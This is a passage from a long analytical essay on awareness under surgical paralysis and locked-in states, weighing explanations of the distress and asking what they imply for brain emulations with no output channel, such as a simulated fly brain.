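This makes a patient's stillness weak evidence of unconsciousness if nobody has spoken to them, even if one hand is free. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of being conscious, and that one in ten conscious patients would signal without prompting, while nine in ten would answer a command. If nobody speaks and the hand does not move, the chance that the patient is conscious falls only to 4.5%. If someone gives a command and gets no answer, it falls to 0.5%. Asking is therefore far more informative than waiting.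 But Pandit goes too far in saying that a patient who does not respond to repeated commands is assuredly well anaesthetised, because the patient may be dreaming or too weak to move the hand.

### Looking for the attempt to move

Rimbert's group are trying to detect awareness from brain activity, without relying on a hand movement. Certain rhythms over the brain's motor areas weaken before and during a real or vividly imagined movement, and one of them rebounds afterwards. A computer might recognise this pattern in a paralysed patient who was trying to move. But nobody knows when the patient will try, so the computer has to search a continuous recording, and it makes more mistakes that way.

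One approach is to send a painless electrical pulse to the median nerve at the wrist. The pulse makes the brain's motor rhythms weaken and rebound, as they do with movement, but an attempt to move at that moment alters the response. The computer therefore only has to examine the few seconds around each pulse. In 16 healthy volunteers, this separated imagined movement from rest more accurately than the usual method without a pulse.

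All the volunteers were awake, had no anaesthetic in their blood and could move normally. Rimbert and colleagues set each pulse strong enough to make the thumb twitch slightly. In a paralysed patient the thumb would stay still, so any part of the brain's response that came from feeling the twitch would be missing. The researchers would have to test the method again in people under neuromuscular block.

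They also depend on an aware patient trying to move. Two aware patients in the Swedish study did not try, and patients with a free hand rarely move it until someone speaks to them. A detector that relies on unprompted attempts could miss such patients. It might work better if someone in the operating theatre also asked the patient to move.

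## Explanations of why paralysis while awake is distressing

A paralysed person's brain keeps sending commands to muscles that cannot respond. In *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, researchers paralysed four awake volunteers and could still detect their attempts to move from scalp recordings. These failed commands may explain why awake paralysis is distressing. Other possible explanations are the person's beliefs about what is happening and the urge to breathe.

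All of these explanations could be partly right. Within a few seconds a person might feel short of air, try to move, fail, and decide that they are dying. But the explanations have different implications for who would suffer most and what would help.

### Commands that produce no movement

Pandit argues that paralysis arouses the brain, whereas anaesthetists traditionally thought it was calming. Muscles constantly send the brain signals about their position and tension, and it seemed reasonable that the brain would become less active without those signals. The "Liverpool technique", now discredited, relied mainly on deep paralysis and used less hypnotic drug. Pandit points out that paralysing drugs leave most other sensation intact, so the brain loses only a small part of its input.

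His theory builds on the work of Ray Guillery, an anatomist who taught him at Oxford. Guillery noticed that the nerve fibres carrying sensation branch on their way to the cortex, and that some branches lead to centres that control movement. A touch can therefore start a response before the cortex has dealt with it. In outline, the loop works like this:

1. A stimulus, such as a surgeon's cut, sends signals to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and to older motor centres such as those in the brainstem.
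2. These centres send a command to the muscles.
3. They also send the cortex news of the stimulus, together with an efference copy, which is an internal copy of the command.
4. The muscles contract. Receptors detect the movement and send new signals back to the brain, known as reafference.
5. The cortex compares these signals with what the command should have produced. If they match, it can stay relaxed. If they don't, it becomes aroused and sends further commands.

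Guillery compared the cortex to a general who hears that the enemy is at the river and that a squadron has already gone to the bridge. The general needs to act only if the squadron fails. The same loop would explain how animals distinguish their own movements from events around them. An earthworm pulls back when something touches it, but not when its own crawling produces the same contact.

Guillery also made the much bolder claim that consciousness itself results from movement. Pandit admits that this is controversial, but a mismatch could arouse the cortex even if Guillery was wrong about consciousness.

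During complete paralysis, the muscles cannot carry out any command, so the expected signals never come back. In Pandit's account, the cortex sends stronger and stronger commands, these fail too, and the rising arousal eventually wakes the patient in distress. He uses the loop to explain four combinations of anaesthesia and paralysis:

| | Anaesthesia | Paralysis | What the patient does | Pandit's explanation |
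|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deep | Any | Nothing | The anaesthetic silences the loop |
| B | Too light | Complete | Tries to move but cannot, and may be traumatised | Nothing matches, so arousal rises |
| C | Light | None | May jerk or grimace, but does not obey commands | The movement matches the command, so the cortex stays calm |
| D | Light | All but one forearm | Squeezes on command, but rarely moves otherwise | Arousal is high, but the squeeze produces a match and stops it rising further |

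Pattern D, the isolated forearm technique, is a problem for the theory. Nearly all the muscles are paralysed, so the mismatch should start out almost as large as in pattern B. Yet patients rarely use their working hand to relieve it. If Pandit is right that constant commands leave them little time to do so, patients left alone for longer should become more aroused and start to move without prompting.

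### The comparison with spinal anaesthesia

Pandit finds some support for his theory in spinal and epidural anaesthesia, in which a local anaesthetic blocks nerves at or near the spinal cord. The block stops commands from reaching the legs and sensations from reaching the brain. Pandit argues that the brain then has no returning signal to compare with its command, so there is no mismatch and patients stay comfortable, and may even feel sleepy. A paralysing drug, by contrast, blocks only the outgoing commands, so the brain still receives signals showing that the body has not moved.

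The contrast between being awake under general paralysis and having a spinal block is weak evidence because the two situations differ in many other ways. Patients with a spinal block can usually breathe, speak and move their arms. They have also agreed to be awake, and can tell someone if they are frightened.

A spinal block does not stop the brain from producing commands either. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) blocked signals to and from the limbs, using a spinal block for the leg and cutting off the blood supply to the arm. When they stimulated the brain's movement areas with magnetic pulses, volunteers felt movement in limbs that had not moved. Without any signals from a limb, the brain may process a commanded movement as if it had happened.

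That could explain why a numb leg is less upsetting than a paralysed one that can still be felt. However, *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* reports that magnetic pulses also produced illusory twitches in people paralysed by a drug, whose limbs could still send signals. Evidently, people can feel a movement that never happened whether or not their limbs can send signals.

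### Trying to move while paralysed

A more direct test is to ask awake, paralysed people to try to move. If failed motor commands are distressing in themselves, trying hard should feel worse than lying still.

In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* (2015), the philosopher Joshua Shepherd compares two experiments in which people were paralysed while awake. In one, Simon Gandevia and his colleagues paralysed themselves and felt a strong sense of effort, as if trying to move something immensely heavy. They also felt illusory movements in the wrong direction. When they tried to bend their fingers, the fingers seemed to straighten slightly. In the other, Lansing and Banzett's four volunteers felt almost nothing in the muscles they were trying to use. One described only a general sense of "I'm trying to move", and another said "I know my brain tried".

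A paralysed person may therefore feel a great weight or none. Gandevia's group suspected that their drug had left some sensors in the muscles active. In a follow-up, they disabled these sensors by cutting off the blood supply. The illusions of movement disappeared, but the sense of trying remained.

Neither set of descriptions mentions panic when the attempt failed. Gandevia and colleagues also found that when the volunteers tried to grip with a paralysed hand, their heart rate rose by 7 to 15 beats a minute and their mean blood pressure by 20 to 32 mmHg. A real grip before paralysis had produced similar increases. If a mismatch were strongly arousing, the failed grip should have produced larger increases. But there were only three volunteers, all of whom expected the grip to fail, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

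The Flinders volunteers also tried to move their paralysed eyes. According to *Visual experiences during paralysis*, they took part in a study of humour while awake and paralysed, which suggests that repeated failed commands do not always lead to runaway arousal.

### How far the mismatch theory goes

Pandit accepts that critics could dismiss the theory as a "theory of convenience" fitted to findings already known, and that it does not itself lead to a testable prediction. He also accepts priming as a rival explanation, because only the patients who woke by accident had no warning. He adds that the theory would be undermined if patterns C and D turned out to be the same, or if neuroscientists found that efference copies were not integral to how the brain works.

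Even so, he concludes that paralysis clearly increases arousal in proportion to its depth, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. He relies on the audit's ratio, which probably depends mainly on which patients complain. In the studies that gave mivacurium to people under propofol, the brain monitor's reading hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against his conclusion, because the monitor is imperfect and the theory predicts extra arousal only when something prompts the person to move.

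Arousal also differs from suffering. Pandit himself writes that arousal "may be distressing dependent on context". His theory might explain why a paralysed patient becomes more alert, but he would still need to explain why one alert patient is terrified and another is interested.

### What patients believe is happening

Psychologists call a person's interpretation of an event an appraisal. In the audit's chapter on patients' experiences, Pandit and colleagues explain that trauma depends partly on whether a person thinks their life is in danger and responds with fear or helplessness. Paralysis makes the person helpless and is also hard to understand. Surgical patients know why they might feel pain, but few have ever been unable to move, and doctors do not routinely discuss awareness with them beforehand. A patient may therefore conclude that they are having a stroke or dying.

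The audit's cases fit this explanation. Catastrophic beliefs were associated with worse symptoms later, while patients who understood the paralysis, or had it explained to them immediately, often did better. One patient felt a tube in their throat, could not breathe, panicked and expected to die. After apparently passing out, the patient realised they were alive only when they heard someone read from their medical notes that they were a smoker. The patient later slept badly and feared anaesthetics.

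Another patient reported dreaming of being paralysed and unable to communicate for a few minutes, but felt comfortable. Staff had failed to turn on the anaesthetic gas for about as long as the dream seemed to last. The patient was probably awake, or nearly so, and believing it was a dream may have prevented fear.

Intensive-care patients also interpret paralysis in different ways. *Patients’ Recollections of Therapeutic Paralysis in the Intensive Care Unit* describes interviews with 11 people paralysed as part of their treatment. Their memories included losing control, fighting or being tied down, and almost dying, but also feeling cared for.

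All this evidence is observational. Believing that one is dying can cause terror, but terror can also cause that belief. The patient who thought they were dreaming may have been calm because the remaining anaesthetic dulled both fear and understanding. People with lasting trauma may also remember their thoughts as more catastrophic than they were.

The panic among the well-informed Cairns anaesthetists is a more serious problem for the appraisal theory, as are the strong reactions of many of the 46 patients awaiting surgery, who felt that they had understood what was happening. A defender could reply that people can know a fact and still feel the opposite, and that the volunteer who "felt" about to die had made a catastrophic appraisal despite their training. This is plausible, but if any frightened person counts as having made such an appraisal, no result could count against the theory.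 A proper test would have to measure belief separately from fear.

Researchers could instead test whether reassurance works by randomly choosing which paralysed patients staff speak to. If this reduced the share of aware patients who were distressed from 60% to 40%, a trial would need about 95 aware patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to enrol roughly 63,000 surgical patients per group if 1.5 in 1,000 were aware, or about 2,400 emergency patients per group if 4% were. A positive result would show that speaking to patients helps, but a kind voice might calm someone without changing what they believe.

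### The urge to breathe

*Air hunger* (2021), a review, describes air hunger as the feeling that grows during a long breath-hold. It gets worse as carbon dioxide builds up or oxygen falls, and eases when the lungs expand. The anxiety and fear that come with it normally drive a person to do something about their breathing, which a paralysed person cannot do.

Physiologists long disagreed about whether the distressing urge to breathe depends on working muscles. Parkes, in *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?*, describes experiments that Campbell ran in the late 1960s. Campbell and a second volunteer took enough curare to paralyse everything except one arm, which they used for signals. Their colleagues then switched off the ventilator for about four minutes. The carbon dioxide pressure in their blood reached about 72 mmHg, against a normal level of around 40, yet neither man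 felt distress or an urge to breathe. Campbell took this as evidence that the feeling comes from the breathing muscles.

Later experiments gave the opposite result. Banzett and colleagues paralysed four unsedated people and ventilated them with extra oxygen at a fixed rate and volume. They secretly varied the carbon dioxide while the volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. At a median carbon dioxide pressure of 35 mmHg the volunteers felt little or no air hunger, but at 44 mmHg all four reported that it was severe. They had given the same ratings at essentially the same levels before they were paralysed, and said afterwards that the air hunger felt like holding their breath.

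Gandevia and colleagues found much the same in their three volunteers. Breathlessness became severe at an average carbon dioxide pressure of 42 to 52 mmHg, depending on how the researchers raised it, and paralysis did not lengthen the time the volunteers could tolerate not breathing.

Parkes thinks Gandevia's experiment may be inconclusive because the volunteers apparently wanted to stop before their carbon dioxide rose above the normal range. But their wish to stop so early is a sign that paralysis had not removed the discomfort. Parkes does not discuss Banzett's experiment. The later experiments together had seven volunteers and Campbell's had two, so it is much more likely that people can feel air hunger without working muscles, although nobody has explained why Campbell's volunteers felt so little.

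Noble, the second of them, has since described a different kind of distress in *Heroic experiments in man by Abraham Guz*. He recalls that as the curare took effect, he could at one stage barely take in a normal breath, which was very distressing until the ventilator took over. He found partial paralysis worse than complete paralysis, the reverse of what Pandit's scale predicts.

Weakness may increase air hunger by making the brain send stronger commands to breathe. In *Acute partial paralysis alters perceptions of air, hunger, work and effort*, Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues (2000) partially paralysed volunteers while keeping their ventilation and carbon dioxide constant. The volunteers' air hunger increased, which the researchers attributed to extra activity in the part of the brainstem that drives breathing.

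According to *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, air hunger arises when the brain's command to breathe increases but ventilation cannot rise enough to satisfy it. Air hunger may therefore also involve a mismatch between a command and its result. Unlike a failed command to move a hand, this mismatch has a simple remedy, because a ventilator can inflate the lungs without help from the muscles.

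This probably explains why relatively few of the audit's patients complained about their breathing. However, Banzett's volunteers suffered severe air hunger at a carbon dioxide pressure of 44 mmHg, just above the upper limit of normal that Parkes gives. A ventilator that keeps carbon dioxide at an acceptable level for an unconscious patient could still leave an awake patient with severe air hunger.

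### A syringe swap lasting 30 seconds

The patient with the abscess, who received suxamethonium by mistake and was aware for 30 seconds, described paralysis, breathlessness and certainty of death. The account therefore gives some support to all three explanations. They differ most clearly over what should have helped:

| Explanation | Source of the distress | What should have helped |
|---|---|---|
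| Motor mismatch | Every attempt to move failed | One working hand, or a fast-acting hypnotic |
| Appraisal | The patient had no innocent explanation for the paralysis | An immediate explanation |
| Air hunger | Carbon dioxide was rising and the lungs were not expanding | Ventilation through a mask |

A healthy person who stops breathing after an ordinary breath out will often feel a strong urge to breathe within about thirty seconds, so air hunger can matter in that time. But carbon dioxide takes time to build up, so it cannot easily explain panic in the first few seconds. Weak breathing might explain that early panic, as it did for Noble.

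A real syringe swap cannot separate the explanations, because the anaesthetist should ventilate the patient, give a hypnotic and explain what is happening, all at the same time. Comparing cases helps a little. The young patient who was paralysed for 15 minutes feared death even though an anaesthetist was ventilating them by mask, so air hunger is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The patient who received an antibiotic instead of thiopentone could not breathe or move for up to two minutes, but was not overly concerned. That patient presumably had both a motor mismatch and air hunger, for up to four times as long as the patient with the abscess.

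Appraisal is the best explanation for such different reactions, although temperament may also have played a part. Air hunger has better experimental support, but matters mainly when ventilation is late or inadequate. The evidence that motor mismatch causes distress is the weakest of the three.

### Which brain systems each explanation needs

Air hunger needs brainstem circuits that control breathing, sensors that respond to blood gases, and brain areas that make the resulting signal unpleasant. The imaging study *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness* found activity in the insula, which processes signals about the state of the body, and in the amygdala, which is involved in fear. The hypothalamus and midbrain were also active.

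Imaging cannot show which of these areas are necessary for air hunger, but studies of a few patients provide clues. *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* describes reduced air hunger in people with tumours of the insula. In *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures*, researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala of three people with epilepsy. The patients stopped breathing and did not resume when the stimulation ended. They felt no urge to breathe, showed no alarm and did not notice that anything had changed. Failing to breathe evidently does not cause air hunger unless the brain responds to it in the usual way.

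Motor mismatch requires sensory pathways, the motor centres that issue commands, and a cortex that receives both the efference copy of those commands and signals from the body. If Pandit is right that arousal is distressing only in some contexts, distress also requires a system that makes the arousal unpleasant.

Appraisal requires enough perception to notice that something is wrong, enough memory and reasoning to interpret it, and a capacity for fear. The audit cannot show which brain areas provide these capacities. A working motor system may not be necessary, since a person who never tried to move could still be frightened by the belief that they were trapped. An emulation with these capacities could be frightened in the same way, even without simulated lungs or muscles.

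## Long-term paralysis: surveys of locked-in patients and brain tests of unresponsive ones

Surgical patients who wake up paralysed lose movement and communication together, without warning, and usually for a few minutes. We therefore can't tell from their reports which loss matters more, or what would happen if the state lasted for years, as it might in an emulation that nobody realised was conscious. Other kinds of paralysis combine these factors differently. Some people have lived for decades almost unable to move, and most of those who answer surveys rate their lives as fairly good. People are usually terrified during sleep paralysis, even though it ends within minutes.

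### Locked-in syndrome

Commands from the brain to the limbs, face and throat pass through the front of the pons, part of the brainstem, and a stroke there can cut off nearly all of them. The midbrain, which is higher up, controls vertical eye movement, so the patient can often still look up and down or blink. The stroke spares the parts of the brain that support thought and wakefulness. In classic locked-in syndrome, patients communicate with a code of eye movements or blinks. In the incomplete form they can also move something else, such as a finger, and in the total form they cannot move even their eyes.

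For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of the French association for locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one replied (54%), and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis. These 65 patients had lived with the syndrome for a median of eight years. They rated their lives on a scale from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as their best period before the stroke. The researchers counted the 47 patients (72%) who chose zero or above as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the 18 unhappy patients.

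Other answers were less positive. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Even among the happy patients, only about half wanted to be resuscitated. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

Patients who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy, but recovering limb movement made no clear difference. This suggests communication matters more than movement, though unhappy patients were also more often dissatisfied with their mobility.

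Happiness was more common among people who had been locked in for longer. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest patients may have died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed the same patients twice, six years apart, for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). Of the 30 who rated their lives both times, 11 gave a higher score the second time, ten the same and nine a lower one. Six more years of near-total paralysis evidently did not make most of them less happy. The scores also show little sign of continuing adaptation, but the patients may have adapted earlier, because they had already been locked in for a median of seven years when the study began.

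Rousseau's patients who relied on a yes-no code had a median score of 2, compared with 3 for the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for suicidal thoughts. But if poor communication makes people suicidal, that adjustment would hide part of its effect.

### Who can answer a survey

Both surveys recruited through the same association, so they probably include many of the same people. Bruno's 72% leaves out 103 of the 168 patients invited. The true figure could be anywhere from 28%, if all of them were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. It is probably below 72%, because patients who replied but skipped the questions needed for the analysis had more pain than those who answered them.

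The surveys also leave out the first months of locked-in syndrome, the period most like awake paralysis during surgery. Most deaths from the syndrome occur in those months, and Bruno's patients were all at least a year past their stroke. Someone who is content after eight years may have been terrified in the first week.

Everyone who took part could also communicate, even if only with help. Being able to communicate does not ensure that others learn of a patient's distress. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff.

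Locked-in patients report a better quality of life than relatives and carers assume, according to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023). Outsiders' guesses, including the horror most people feel at the idea of being locked in, are therefore weak evidence of how patients who cannot answer feel.

### When the eyes stop moving

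Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Eye movement is usually among the last abilities lost. Most patients die before losing it, but those who choose long-term ventilation may live until they have no reliable movement left. Doctors call this the completely locked-in state, and it is the closest long-term human parallel to an emulation without an output channel. Adama and Bogdan (2025) point out in *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* that once all movement has gone, nobody can independently check whether the patient is conscious at a given moment.

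Researchers have tried to communicate with these patients through brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into a signal a computer can use. Early attempts failed. In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer asked whether goal-directed thinking might die out in people whose intentions never have an effect.

In 2017 Birbaumer, Ujwal Chaudhary and others reported that completely locked-in patients could answer yes-no questions. The team shone light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. PLOS, which published the paper, wrote on its blog that the patients' answers about their quality of life were overwhelmingly positive.

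Those answers should no longer count as evidence. In its 2019 announcement *Scientific Misconduct*, the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, said an inquiry had found three cases of misrepresentation in this paper and a later one. The publisher withdrew both. Birbaumer went to court, and in 2022 the DFG announced that a settlement would end the sanctions early. The court made no final ruling on the allegations. The inquiry examined how the data were handled and did not decide whether communication with such patients is possible.

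### A man who spelled with a tone

In the best-documented case, some of the same researchers later placed two grids of electrodes in the motor cortex of a man in his thirties with ALS (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*). While he could still move his eyes, he had asked for a way to communicate after he lost that ability.

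When someone moved his fingers for him, the electrodes picked up a clear response, so sensation was still reaching his cortex. But when the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, they found no consistent signal. The attempted-movement detector that Rimbert's group proposed for surgical patients might well have missed him.

After almost three months, the researchers tried another method. They converted the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone and asked the man to raise or lower it. He learned to do this within two weeks, and then used a high tone for yes and a low one for no while a synthesised voice offered him letters. Over the following year he tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Three of the researchers judged what was intelligible.

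On his second day of free spelling, he thanked the team. Many later messages were about parts of his care, such as keeping his head straight or putting more gel on his eyes. He also asked for a beer, wanted to hear an album by the band Tool loud, and invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*.

His messages do not read like those of someone in constant terror. But he wrote them after regaining a means of communication, so they are poor evidence of how he felt during the roughly four months without one. He may also have kept some movement, because the researchers found slight differences in his eye movements when they averaged many yes and no answers.

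Implants that decode attempted speech have progressed much further. A man with ALS used one independently for two years and works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). One system has a delay of only 10 milliseconds, and a former singer used an implant to sing a scale (The Straits Times, 2026, *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing*). Such implants need a clear signal when the person tries to speak. The man who spelled with a tone produced no such signal when he tried to move his tongue, so they might not have helped him.

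### Answers from scalp recordings

Two studies have obtained answers without surgery. One of them, *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, describes an ALS patient who learned to control a computer by looking at flickering lights and could still answer yes-no questions after becoming completely locked in.

*EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 58-year-old man who could no longer reliably keep his eyes open. He answered yes by strengthening certain brain rhythms and no by letting them return to normal. His answers in the last session indicated that he was uncomfortable, his back hurt, and he wanted his lower back massaged.

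If the decoding was right, this is a rare report of distress from someone with no other output. The researchers could not check the answers directly, so they counted an answer as correct if his caretaker felt confident in it, and the last session had only four such questions. In the same session, his answers to general-knowledge questions were no better than chance. He may have tried harder when the question was about his own pain, but a caretaker who knew him well may also have found a plausible answer convincing.

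### Whether consciousness survives

In *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025) argue that some patients in the final stage of ALS are no longer conscious. They examined two men. Three months after the first man last communicated with his eyes, his EEG showed that he could still count unusual tones when asked. Ten months later the response was gone, and he had twice failed to control a brain-computer interface. The second man never showed a reliable response. Both had severe brain shrinkage and low metabolism throughout the brain, much like patients in a vegetative state.

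Gobert's group concede that they cannot prove the absence of awareness. A failed interface test is especially weak evidence, because three people locked in by brainstem injuries could not control the same kind of interface either (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024, *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*). The scans are stronger evidence, but they do not show why consciousness might have faded. The disease may have spread through the brain, or the brain may have deteriorated after losing so much input and output. Only the second explanation would be relevant to an emulation, and evidence from two patients cannot settle which is right.

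### Following commands in a scanner

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes but never respond to anyone. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how Adrian Owen's team scanned the brain of a young woman in this state in 2006. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Each task increased blood flow in the same regions as it did in healthy volunteers. When a patient follows commands mentally but doesn't visibly respond, neurologists call it cognitive motor dissociation. An EEG can detect it too, for example by showing a change when the patient tries to open and close a hand.

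Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 patients at six centres in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded to commands with brain activity that showed on a scan or EEG. About half of the 60 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The others had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, so 25% may not apply to patients elsewhere.

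The tests miss many people who can follow commands. Of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed. If the tests missed the same proportion of capable patients in the unresponsive group and never gave false positives, about 65% of that group could follow commands. That figure is too speculative to rely on, because the two groups had different injuries and abilities, but it shows that a failed test is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a woman who failed an imagery test and said, after recovering, that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

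False positives are also possible. The scan and EEG results agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuates or that the two methods measure different abilities. Random errors would also produce poor agreement, although the centres set strict thresholds to limit them.

Passing the test shows that a patient can understand an instruction and follow it for several minutes, but not how the patient feels, since someone could imagine playing tennis while calm, bored or desperate. Doctors could in principle ask yes-or-no questions about feelings, with one imagined activity for yes and another for no, but few of these patients can sustain attention well enough to answer.

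Much of the later research has concerned recovery. Hawkins reports that about 60% of patients with this hidden awareness do not regain even partial independence. She argues that they may suffer from fear and isolation as well as pain, but she relies mainly on philosophical arguments because there is so little testimony. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* argues, more hopefully, that such patients can still feel pleasure and may have lives that are broadly good from moment to moment. Both views are reasonable guesses, since hardly anyone has been able to ask these patients about their experience.

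### Sleep paralysis

During the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams, the brain blocks the motor neurons so that people do not act out their dreams. *Sleep paralysis in Italy* explains that a person sometimes begins to wake before the block has lifted. They are conscious but cannot move or speak, usually for a few seconds or minutes, though their eyes and breathing muscles still work. Estimates of how many people ever experience sleep paralysis range from 7.6% (*Prevalence and Clinical Picture of Sleep Paralysis in a Polish Student Sample*) to 30% (*Prevalence and Clinical Characteristics of Sleeping Paralysis*, which combined 76 studies).

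Sleep paralysis almost always causes overwhelming fear, according to the review *The neuropharmacology of sleep paralysis hallucinations*. People report this fear whether or not they hallucinate. The review found no evidence that extreme fear becomes less common after repeated episodes or once people know the neurological cause. Knowing the cause might still help, but testing this would require comparing similar people who had and had not learned it.

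The review proposes that this sleep state activates the brain's fear circuits directly, and that thoughts such as "I am dying" then make the fear worse. If so, immobility may not be the main cause of the fear, and sleep paralysis is a poor guide to how other kinds of paralysis feel. Chest pain, choking and shortness of breath are also common, and *Characteristics of Sleep Paralysis and Its Association With PTSD* (2026) reports that about 75% of people hallucinate. Fear without an outside cause still matters for emulations, because an emulation with badly adjusted fear circuits could be terrified whether or not it noticed that it could not move.

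### Separating the factors

These groups separate some of the factors better than others:

| | Remaining movement | Communication | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in survey respondents | Eyes, often some limb movement | Yes, sometimes very slow | Years |
| Completely locked-in patients | None that is reliable | Through a computer, if at all | Months or years |
| Patients with hidden awareness | No visible response to commands | Rarely possible | Weeks to years |
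| People with sleep paralysis | Eyes and breathing | No | Seconds or minutes |

The locked-in surveys are good evidence that near-total immobility does not always make people unhappy, even when it lasts for years. They also count against any version of the motor-mismatch theory in which failed commands keep causing distress indefinitely.

The effect of novelty is less clear. Locked-in patients may become used to their condition, whereas people with sleep paralysis often stay frightened after many episodes. But the surveys of locked-in patients measure overall quality of life rather than panic during an episode, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

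None of the groups isolates the effect of losing communication. That would require reports from people who had been fully conscious for a long time with no way to communicate. The links with speech and yes-no codes suggest that communication matters, but they come from people who could all communicate to some extent.

Communication also lets patients get practical help. The man who spelled with a tone could ask for gel when his eyes were dry. A patient with no way to ask might have to endure the same dry eyes for years, even if paralysis itself felt no worse. Because surveys only include people who can ask for help, they cannot show what life is like without that ability.

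## Brain simulations now running and the outputs they have

By late 2026, researchers could simulate nearly every neuron in a fruit fly's brain and run simplified networks with as many neurons as a human brain. None of these systems is a complete emulation, and most have no body. The table shows the inputs and outputs of some of the main ones. Most of the details come from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

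| System | What enters | What the software models | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (OpenWorm) | No sensation from the body yet | A nervous system of about 300 neurons | Signals that make a simulated body crawl |
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | Simulated chemical cues | 136 neurons in detail | Signals to 96 simulated muscles |
| Larval zebrafish | Recordings of past brain activity | Activity across most of the brain | A prediction of later activity |
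| Fly brain | Artificial activation of taste or touch neurons | About 127,400 simple neurons | Firing rates only |
| Virtual fly | Taste, dust and some vision | The fly brain model plus a visual model | Commands to a simulated body |
| Mouse visual cortex | Moving images | About 230,000 neurons | Firing rates only |
| Whole mouse cortex | Little detailed sensory input | Nearly 10 million detailed neurons | Simulated neural activity |

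Only the worms and the virtual fly have bodies. OpenWorm's neurons can move its body but receive no sensation from it, the reverse of a paralysed patient who is aware. In the systems without bodies, researchers can read the simulated neurons' activity, but the neurons have no output channel.

### A fly brain without a body

Philip Shiu and his colleagues published the fly brain model in 2024. They took its wiring from a map of an adult fly's brain and made each neuron very simple. A simulated neuron adds up its input, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

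strength = ± (number of synapses) × *W*

A connection's sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. *W* is the same for every connection and was the only number the team had to tune. They activated sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and adjusted *W* until MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

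The team then used the model to predict responses to other tastes and to movement of the antennae. Of the 164 predictions they compared with experiments, 91% were right, according to Zanichelli's survey. (Shiu is one of the survey's authors, and he also worked on the virtual fly.)

When MN9 fires, the model produces a motor command, but no feeding tube extends and no taste of food follows.

The model is also much quieter than a living brain, because its neurons fire only when researchers stimulate the network. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation and leaves out their slower effects on how circuits respond.

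### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, cleans itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
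2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few chosen neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as to turn or walk forward.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

Very few neurons control the simulated fly's body. The neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 steer it, oDN1 sets its forward speed, another type starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

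In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up, then carries on and eats. Signals from a separate model of the visual system enter the brain model but hardly affect what the fly does. The brain model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

When the team activates the neurons that detect an approaching object, the brain model activates neurons that would make a real fly flee. The virtual body cannot carry out this escape command because the team has not yet given it an escape behaviour. Nothing suggests that this frightens the model, but the case shows how easily a command can be blocked when engineers connect one behaviour at a time.

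### Why critics deny that it is an uploaded animal

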